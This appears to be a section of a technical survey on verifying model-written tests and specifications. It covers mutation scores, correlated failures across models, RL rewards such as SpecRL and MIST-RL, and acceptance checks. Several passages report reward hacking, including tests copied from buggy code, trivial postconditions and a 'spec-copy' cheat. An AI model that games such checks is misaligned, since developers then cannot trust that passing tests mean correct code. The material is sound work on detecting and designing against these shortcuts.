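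The example has to expose the mistake, though. For [5, 5], the correct result is [5] in either order, so the pasted loop would pass. An agent that misreads the docstring will also get the example wrong. None of the studies described here measures how much a citation rule, with or without an example, reduces copying.

### Comparing the test with the function

A tool could also look for copying directly, by measuring how closely the test's code resembles the function's. This would find a literal paste, but the faulty dedupe shows how badly it can mislead. Here are two ways for a test to compute the expected result:

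```python
# Version A
expected = list(dict.fromkeys(xs))[::-1]

# Version B
seen, expected = set(), []
for x in xs:
    if x not in seen:
        seen.add(x)
        expected.append(x)
```

A similarity check would pass Version A and flag Version B, even though only B exposes the bug. Version A looks nothing like the shipped loop but requires the same wrong order. Version B differs from the loop only in one call and the name of the list.

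Programs can also resemble each other without copying. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They compared the solutions with CodeBLEU, a similarity score from 0 to 1 that combines shared wording, syntax and data flow. Pairs of solutions to the same problem averaged 0.41 in Python and 0.58 in C++. The C++ average was 0.76 for pairs from the same model and 0.55 for pairs from different models.

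A tool that flagged high similarity would therefore raise many false alarms, especially when one model writes both the function and the test. The similarity score might help a reviewer decide which tests to read first, but it can't show whether the expected behaviour came from the function.

### Running the test on another version

Comparing behaviour is more informative. The pasted loop fails when someone runs it on a correct dedupe. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* concludes that only a corrected version can reveal a fault-enforcing test, but a single correct output for the right input, as in the worked example, also reveals one.

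A tester who already had the corrected version would know about the bug. Without it, she can usually get a second implementation, written from the docstring by a person or model that hasn't seen the first.

| Test | Shipped code | Second version is correct | Second version has the same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted loop | passes | fails | passes |
| Full specification | fails | passes | fails |

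If the second version is correct, each test passes on one version and fails on the other. The tester can't tell from this which test to keep, because the results would look the same if the shipped code were right and the second version wrong. But the tester now has a specific input on which the versions disagree, such as [0, 1], and can look up the answer in the docstring. That takes much less work than reviewing a whole test without knowing where the problem might be.

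If the second version repeats the mistake, the comparison is misleading. The pasted loop passes on both versions and the specification fails on both, so the specification looks faulty.

### Properties from another model

An alternative to a second implementation is to have another model write the properties. He, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation*, argue that properties can break the "cycle of self-deception" in which a model's tests contain the same misunderstanding as its code.

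In one example, a function should factor 12 into [2, 2, 3]. The faulty code moves on to the next candidate after finding a factor, so it returns [2, 3], and an example-based test with the same flaw also expects [2, 3]. Testing the property that the factors multiply to the original number catches the bug, because 2 × 3 is 6.

In Property-Generated Solver, one agent writes the code and another writes properties from the problem description. Before using a property, the second agent checks that the property accepts the correct outputs in the problem's public examples. This check would have caught the pasted dedupe loop if an example had shown the order. The second agent also looks for properties that reject a wrong output from an earlier version of the code. Of the problems that models found hard to solve directly, the system solved 23.1% to 37.3% more than earlier methods that rely on example-based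 tests.

That gain doesn't isolate the effect of independence, because the system also changes the feedback the coding agent gets, for instance by choosing short failing inputs. The agents also aren't fully separated. The printed prompt for writing properties has a slot for the candidate solution, so the model may be given the code it's supposed to check independently.

The factoring example also depends on the model having made a slip in the algorithm while still being able to state what factoring means. If it had believed the task was to list the distinct primes, it would have had no reason to write the product property. For dedupe, a model that took "order of first occurrence" to mean newest first would put that order into both its code and its property. It might still write a correct "no duplicates" property, but the wrongly ordered code would pass it.

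*Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, by Holloway, Wang and colleagues, provides more direct evidence. It uses X-PBT, a 2026 method for evaluating programs with model-written properties, on programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote for two benchmarks of short tasks. Of the programs that passed the unit tests, 2.8% to 15.3% failed a model-written property. On one of the benchmarks, MBPP+, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that had also passed a hidden test suite still failed a property.

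The researchers then rotated the models that wrote the properties to see whether models were biased when testing their own code, and concluded that such bias doesn't explain the failure rates. This suggests that a model can find faults in its own programs by writing properties for them. But a program passes if the property contains the same mistake, so a failure rate can't measure how many mistakes all the models shared.

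X-PBT also shows that reference solutions can be wrong. Of the failures examined by hand, 26% exposed bugs in the benchmarks' own reference solutions. A correct test can therefore fail on a reference solution, though the 26% is a share of the examined failures, not of the solutions. The experiment on hiding the code also used reference solutions, from MBPP and an extended HumanEval, so it may have misjudged some tests.

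### Whether separate authors make the same mistakes

A second author is useful only if her mistakes differ from the first author's. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of whether they do. It studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. Some engineers had also proposed testing programs by running two versions on many inputs and assuming that the output was right whenever they agreed. A property that compares the code with a second implementation relies on the same assumption.

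Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program passed 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran them all on a million more. Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed.

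To see how often programs would fail together by chance, let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which program i fails. If failures are independent, the probabilities that no program fails and that exactly one fails on a given input are

P₀ = ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ) and P₁ = Σᵢ pᵢ ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − pⱼ).

The expected number of inputs on which at least two programs fail is then 1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁), or roughly 130 for these programs. The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

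Some of the shared faults were misconceptions. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true with limited numerical precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which researchers had already corrected after an earlier experiment. They warned that their result came from one small program and might not apply to others.

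Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same specification. It tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 initial tests. On a million inputs, 27 programs never failed, but at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs. If failures were independent, the expected number would be 115.

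Using different companies' agents didn't prevent shared failures. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

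Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, more than half of the first average comes from one program with 10,469 failures, which two better programs can easily outvote. At the 95th percentile, the number of failures fell only from 429 to 419. A second opinion therefore protects well against an unusual mistake but much less against a common one.

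Nogueira and colleagues' results on contest problems support the same conclusion. Among programs that passed three basic tests, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. For edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, this rose to 72%. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, or 24% if all five came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. It's therefore better to get properties from a different model than to prompt the same one again, although many of the models in this study were small or old.

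Models also share mistakes outside programming. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Some of this agreement is chance, since there were only a few answers to choose from. But a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, even though 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

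It isn't clear whether stronger models make this better or worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. On the contest problems, stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones, though repeated solutions by the same model still tended to fail together.

A property can sometimes avoid a shared misconception by leaving out the calculation where it occurs. For the circle condition, a test could choose a centre and a radius, generate three points inside that circle, and require the program to report that they fit. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit in a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13, so a program that made the common mistake would fail. A model that confused the two circles could still write this test correctly, because the test calculates neither. Ron and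 colleagues didn't try such a test.

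## Strength scores as training rewards and acceptance rules

The scores described so far measure properties that an agent has already written. If developers train an agent on such a score, or reject tests that fall below a threshold, the agent will tend to write whatever scores well, which for mutation score includes properties that copy the code under test.

### What a mutation reward pays for

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same task, a program gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes the better-paid answers more likely. A simple reward for a property is

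reward = P × M,

where P is 1 if the property passes on the current code and 0 if it fails, and M is its mutation score. On the correct dedupe with its six mutants, the pasted loop earns 6/6 and "no duplicates and same elements" earns 5/6. The full specification also earns 6/6, no more than the copy.

For the faulty dedupe, which puts each new element at the front, the pasted loop and the two invariants receive the same reward as before, but the full specification receives none.

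Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, use a common training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with others to the same task. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. For a group made up of these three tests, the advantages would be:

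| Test | Correct dedupe | Faulty dedupe |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted loop | +0.71 | +0.89 |
| No duplicates and same elements | −1.41 | +0.51 |
| Full specification | +0.71 | −1.40 |

On the faulty code, training would discourage the only test that reveals the bug. On the correct code, it would discourage the two invariants just as strongly for missing a single mutant, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences.

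A trainer who has a correct version of the function can keep it hidden from the agent and calculate both P and M from it. With the faulty dedupe, the pasted loop then earns 0, the invariants earn 5/6 and the full specification earns 1, so the order reverses. Requiring a property to pass on both versions wouldn't work as well, because the full specification would still earn nothing. If the current code is correct, the hidden version behaves the same way, so the rewards don't change.

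The hidden version therefore helps only if enough of the training code is faulty. Suppose a share q of the functions is faulty and the agent can't tell which ones. If it always copies, it earns 1 − q on average. If it always attempts a full specification, it earns s on average, where s is its probability of success and a failed attempt earns nothing. With 10% of the functions faulty and an 80% success rate, copying earns 0.9 and specifying earns 0.8. A trainer could avoid rewarding copying by planting a bug in every function, much as PBT-Bench does. A faithful copy would then earn nothing, as long as the test inputs reach the bug.

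*MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write unit tests one after another, using a reward close to P × M. A test that doesn't pass on the current code is penalized and ends the sequence. A test that passes but kills no new mutants is also penalized. A test that passes and kills new mutants gets a reward that increases with the number of new kills.

On one benchmark, the trained model's tests killed 74.0% of mutants, compared with 45.5% for an earlier test-writing model. But when the tests were used to pick out correct programs from ten candidates, accuracy improved by only 3.05%. This gain may be smaller partly because no test can find a correct program when all ten candidates are wrong.

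The redundancy penalty would also penalize independent tests. If the first test contained a loop pasted from the implementation, it would kill every mutant, and a specification written from the docstring would then be penalized for killing no additional ones.

### SpecRL

SpecRL rewards the rejection of wrong outputs instead of the killing of mutants. It trains models to write specifications for existing Dafny methods, along with the loop invariants and other annotations that the verifier needs. Huang and colleagues build the wrong outputs before training starts:

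1. A language model proposes inputs for the method, five by default.
2. The method runs on each input, which gives the observed output.
3. The language model proposes three wrong outputs per input, aimed at mistakes that a weak specification might accept.
4. A second model looks for weaknesses that the set misses, and the process repeats if it finds any.

For a method that should return the largest element of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the wrong outputs include 3, 14 (the sum) and 100. A postcondition that only requires the result to be at least as large as every element rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100. These outputs are more targeted than the fixed alterations in Spec-Harness, but a model has to generate them.

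The reward has four parts, and a specification that fails one stage gets nothing for later stages:

| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| The answer contains Dafny code | 0.05 |
| The code compiles | 0.15 |
| The verifier proves that the method meets the specification | 0.30 |
| The specification rejects wrong outputs | 0.50 × share rejected |

With the eight altered outputs used earlier for dedupe, "no duplicates" would earn 0.63, adding "same elements" would raise that to 0.94, and the full specification would earn 1. If the full specification compiles but the verifier can't prove it, it earns only 0.20. A postcondition of "true" would otherwise earn 0.50, so the researchers give such trivial specifications zero. They also give zero if the model changes the method or adds unproved assumptions. "The result is no longer than the input" accepts all eight altered outputs but would still earn 0.50,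 because it isn't trivial in this sense.

The researchers trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 4,389 programs. The models had already learned Dafny from examples, and the researchers sampled eight answers per program at each step. Building 58,256 wrong outputs for training and evaluation cost about $250, and the four training runs took about 3,160 GPU-hours.

They then tested the models on 232 longer programs from contest problems. The table shows the largest model's results with eight attempts per program. ReForm-style training replaces the last stage with a yes-or-no reward for proving that the new specification implies an existing reference specification.

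| Training | Programs verified | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 11.21% | 21.35% |
| ReForm-style reward | 14.22% | 19.98% |
| SpecRL | 16.81% | 27.00% |

One method in the data, which checks whether a list contains an item with a given name, shows why a graded reward can do better than the yes-or-no reward. The reference specification requires only that the item be in the list if the method returns true, which rejects two of eight wrong outputs. The ReForm-trained model added that the method must return true if the first item matches. This rejects five of the eight and already earns the full yes-or-no reward. The SpecRL-trained model required the method to return true exactly when any item matches, which rejects all eight.

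To isolate the effect of the last stage, the researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model without it, rewarding only verification. With one attempt per program, the share of wrong outputs rejected was 17.80% before reinforcement learning, 19.11% with the verification reward alone and 22.24% with the full reward. Most of the gain therefore came from the last stage, although the comparison seems to rest on one training run for each reward.

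Removing the verification stage instead raised the share to 29.42%, but the model then verified fewer programs than before reinforcement learning. It had learned to write specifications that rejected wrong outputs but failed verification. The rejection figures are higher than the share of programs verified, so they must give some credit to unverified specifications, which may be too strict.

Huang and colleagues don't examine whether the trained models restate the implementation. They define completeness relative to the program, "rather than inferring intent that is not present in the code". The faulty dedupe would return [2, 1, 3] for [3, 1, 3, 2]. A model generating plausible wrong outputs could easily produce [3, 1, 2], the correct answer, and SpecRL would then reward specifications for rejecting it.

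### Penalising restated algorithms

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis about training on verifier feedback, does report this kind of shortcut, which it calls "specification hacking". The hacks included trivial postconditions and helper functions that directly encode the target behaviour, both of which earned high rewards.

In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explicitly penalise specifications that restate a solution algorithm. They train models to turn a programming problem in English into a specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The model sees test cases but no implementation. A specification earns a reward of 1 if it passes every stage, and otherwise a fixed amount that depends on the first stage it fails. It earns 0.2 if it gives wrong results on the test cases, but only 0.1 if it passes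 them and a language-model judge decides that it restates a solution algorithm.

A specification that restates the algorithm passes the tests but gets a lower reward than one that fails them, because GRPO reinforces any answer that scores above its group's average. When the researchers recalculated the advantages with a reward of 0.3 instead of 0.1 for restated algorithms, these specifications received positive advantages in groups where no answer passed every stage. Training would then have encouraged them on the hardest problems.

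The judges seem to be necessary. Without them, the model restated the given test cases as its specification, and its training reward kept rising while its performance on held-out problems fell. Training with the judges raised the larger model's success rate on the main benchmark from 18.7% to 65.7%, and expert reviewers approved 90 of 100 accepted specifications.

However, this judge checks for an algorithm, which doesn't separate copies from independent specifications. The 92-line cronie model contains an algorithm, so the judge might well have penalised the test that exposed the Monday bug. The property "the result lists the distinct elements in reverse order of first occurrence" contains none, but an agent could have inferred it from the faulty dedupe.

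### Half mutants and half review

*P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Lean4Commit0, a benchmark in which specifications are admitted based on a combined score. Agents must write Lean programs and prove them correct. The tasks come from 108 open-source libraries in Python, Rust, C, C++ and Java, and an agent translates the expected behaviour of each library's main functions into Lean theorems.

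Every specification must first accept the outputs that the original library gives on its test inputs. It then gets the score

quality = 0.5 × mutation + 0.5 × review.

The mutation part is the percentage of behaviour-changing mutants that the specification rejects. For the review part, a language model gives the specification a mark from 1 to 5, which the researchers convert to a percentage. They tell the model that a specification shouldn't be a tautology or repeat another one, should depend on the functions being implemented, and shouldn't be provable by `rfl` or `decide`. Both are simple Lean proof commands, and `rfl` proves statements whose two sides reduce to the same thing, such as f(x) = f(x).

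The mutation part catches weak properties that look sensible. A reviewer could give "no duplicates" full marks because it is relevant and isn't a tautology, but it rejects only half of dedupe's six mutants. Its quality score can therefore be at most 75%, below the benchmark's threshold of 80%. The review part catches duplicate properties, which don't change how many mutants a set rejects, and tests that kill mutants through crashes.

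Because the score is an average, a high score on one part can make up for a low score on the other. A specification that misses 40% of the mutants still reaches 80% if the reviewer gives it 5 out of 5, and one that rejects every mutant needs only 3 out of 5 from the reviewer. A separate minimum for each part would prevent this. The admitted specifications average 98.6% for mutation and 82.7% for review, but these figures are high partly because the agent revised the specifications until they passed.

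Neither part is designed to catch copied logic. A theorem containing dedupe's loop would reject every mutant, depend on the function, not be a tautology, and not be provable by `rfl` while the implementation is blank. An agent solving the task could then copy the loop from the theorem into its program. The instructions for P³, the researchers' own agent, warn against this "spec-copy" cheat. If the original library has a bug that its test inputs trigger, the first check also excludes any specification that contradicts the buggy behavior.

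### An acceptance check in order of cost

A team that receives properties from an agent can combine these methods, starting with the cheapest. It first runs each property on the current code. A property that fails here needs someone to decide whether the property or the code is wrong, because discarding it automatically would throw away the full specification of the faulty dedupe. The properties that pass go through four steps:

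1. Count how many times each assertion runs. A property with no assertion, or one that never runs, goes back to the agent.
2. Run the properties on mutants of the code, and subtract the mutants that a bare call also kills.
3. Have a person or a model that hasn't seen the code write a second implementation from the documentation, and run the properties on it.
4. For each property, find the sentence in the documentation that supports it, and work out at least one expected output by hand.

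For 10 properties, 50 mutants and 20 inputs, the costs would be roughly:

| Step | Calls to the function | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Count assertions | 10 × 20 = 200 | None |
| Run mutants | 10 × 50 × 20 = 10,000 | Generating the mutants |
| Run a second implementation | 10 × 20 = 200 | Writing it and settling disagreements |
| Inspect the source | None | About 30 minutes, at three minutes per property |

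The 10,000 calls take ten seconds if each takes a millisecond, and about 17 minutes if each takes 100 milliseconds. A property that calls the function twice needs twice as many calls, and the bare call adds another 1,000.

The real number is usually lower because a property can stop at its first failure. If each property kills 40 mutants after three inputs on average and misses the other ten, it needs 40 × 3 + 10 × 20 = 320 calls, or 3,200 for all ten. The team should turn off shrinking for these runs, since it would add many more calls.

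Twenty inputs mainly catch the easy mutants, so it makes sense to rerun the survivors with 100 inputs. In this example, that adds up to 10,000 calls. The mutants should stay hidden from the agent.

The next table shows which step would first expose some of the dedupe tests described earlier.

| Test | First step that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Only calls dedupe | Counting assertions |
| Catches and ignores its own failed assertions | Mutants |
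| `dedupe(xs) == dedupe(xs)` | Mutants |
| Pasted faulty loop | Second implementation, if that one is correct |
| Pasted correct loop | Inspecting the source |

The team can keep the pasted correct loop but shouldn't count it as evidence that the code is right. If reading all ten properties takes too long, the reader can start with those that fail on the second implementation and those that protect money or private data. This would miss mistakes that both implementations share.

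### How independent tests compare with a high score

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) provides some evidence that a high mutation score isn't enough. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services from specifications, and tests for them. The same model, in a fresh context, then wrote more tests, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. Sion and April ran all the tests on versions of the services containing 46 planted faults, and repeated the experiment five times.

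| Tests | Mutation score | Planted faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Written with the code | 95.2% | 85.1% |
| Fresh context, specification only | 96.3% | 90.6% |
| Fresh context, specification and then code | 99.3% | 95.4% |

The first set of tests already had a mutation score that most teams would accept, but it missed about one planted fault in seven. Two of the missed faults tied a payment idempotency key and a pagination cursor to a single login session instead of to the user. The original model had correctly tied both to the user every time, but had never tested for it.

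Over the five runs, tests in the last set written before the model saw the code caught a planted fault that the set's later tests missed 27 times, while the reverse happened 7 times. A verifier from another company, GPT-5.5, found only 85.1% of the faults. That doesn't settle whether a different model is worth using, because the study compared just one pair of models and the code under test contained no misreadings of the specification, which is where a second model should help most.

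For the same reason, the study can't measure how often such a check would stop faulty code, but it does show how often one can stop correct code. With the last set of tests, a rule that blocked release whenever any test failed would have blocked the correct program in 14 of 15 cases. A defect in the researchers' test runner caused much of this, but the rule would still have blocked the correct program in eight cases after they fixed it.

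Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests were wrong, but a strict rule works only if every test is right. If 1% of tests are wrong, independently, a set of 50 contains at least one wrong test about 40% of the time. Sion and April therefore let the model that wrote the code dispute a failure by citing the specification, and leave the release decision to a person. They show that model the failing input and the violated requirement, but not the test, so it can't fit its code to the test's assertions.
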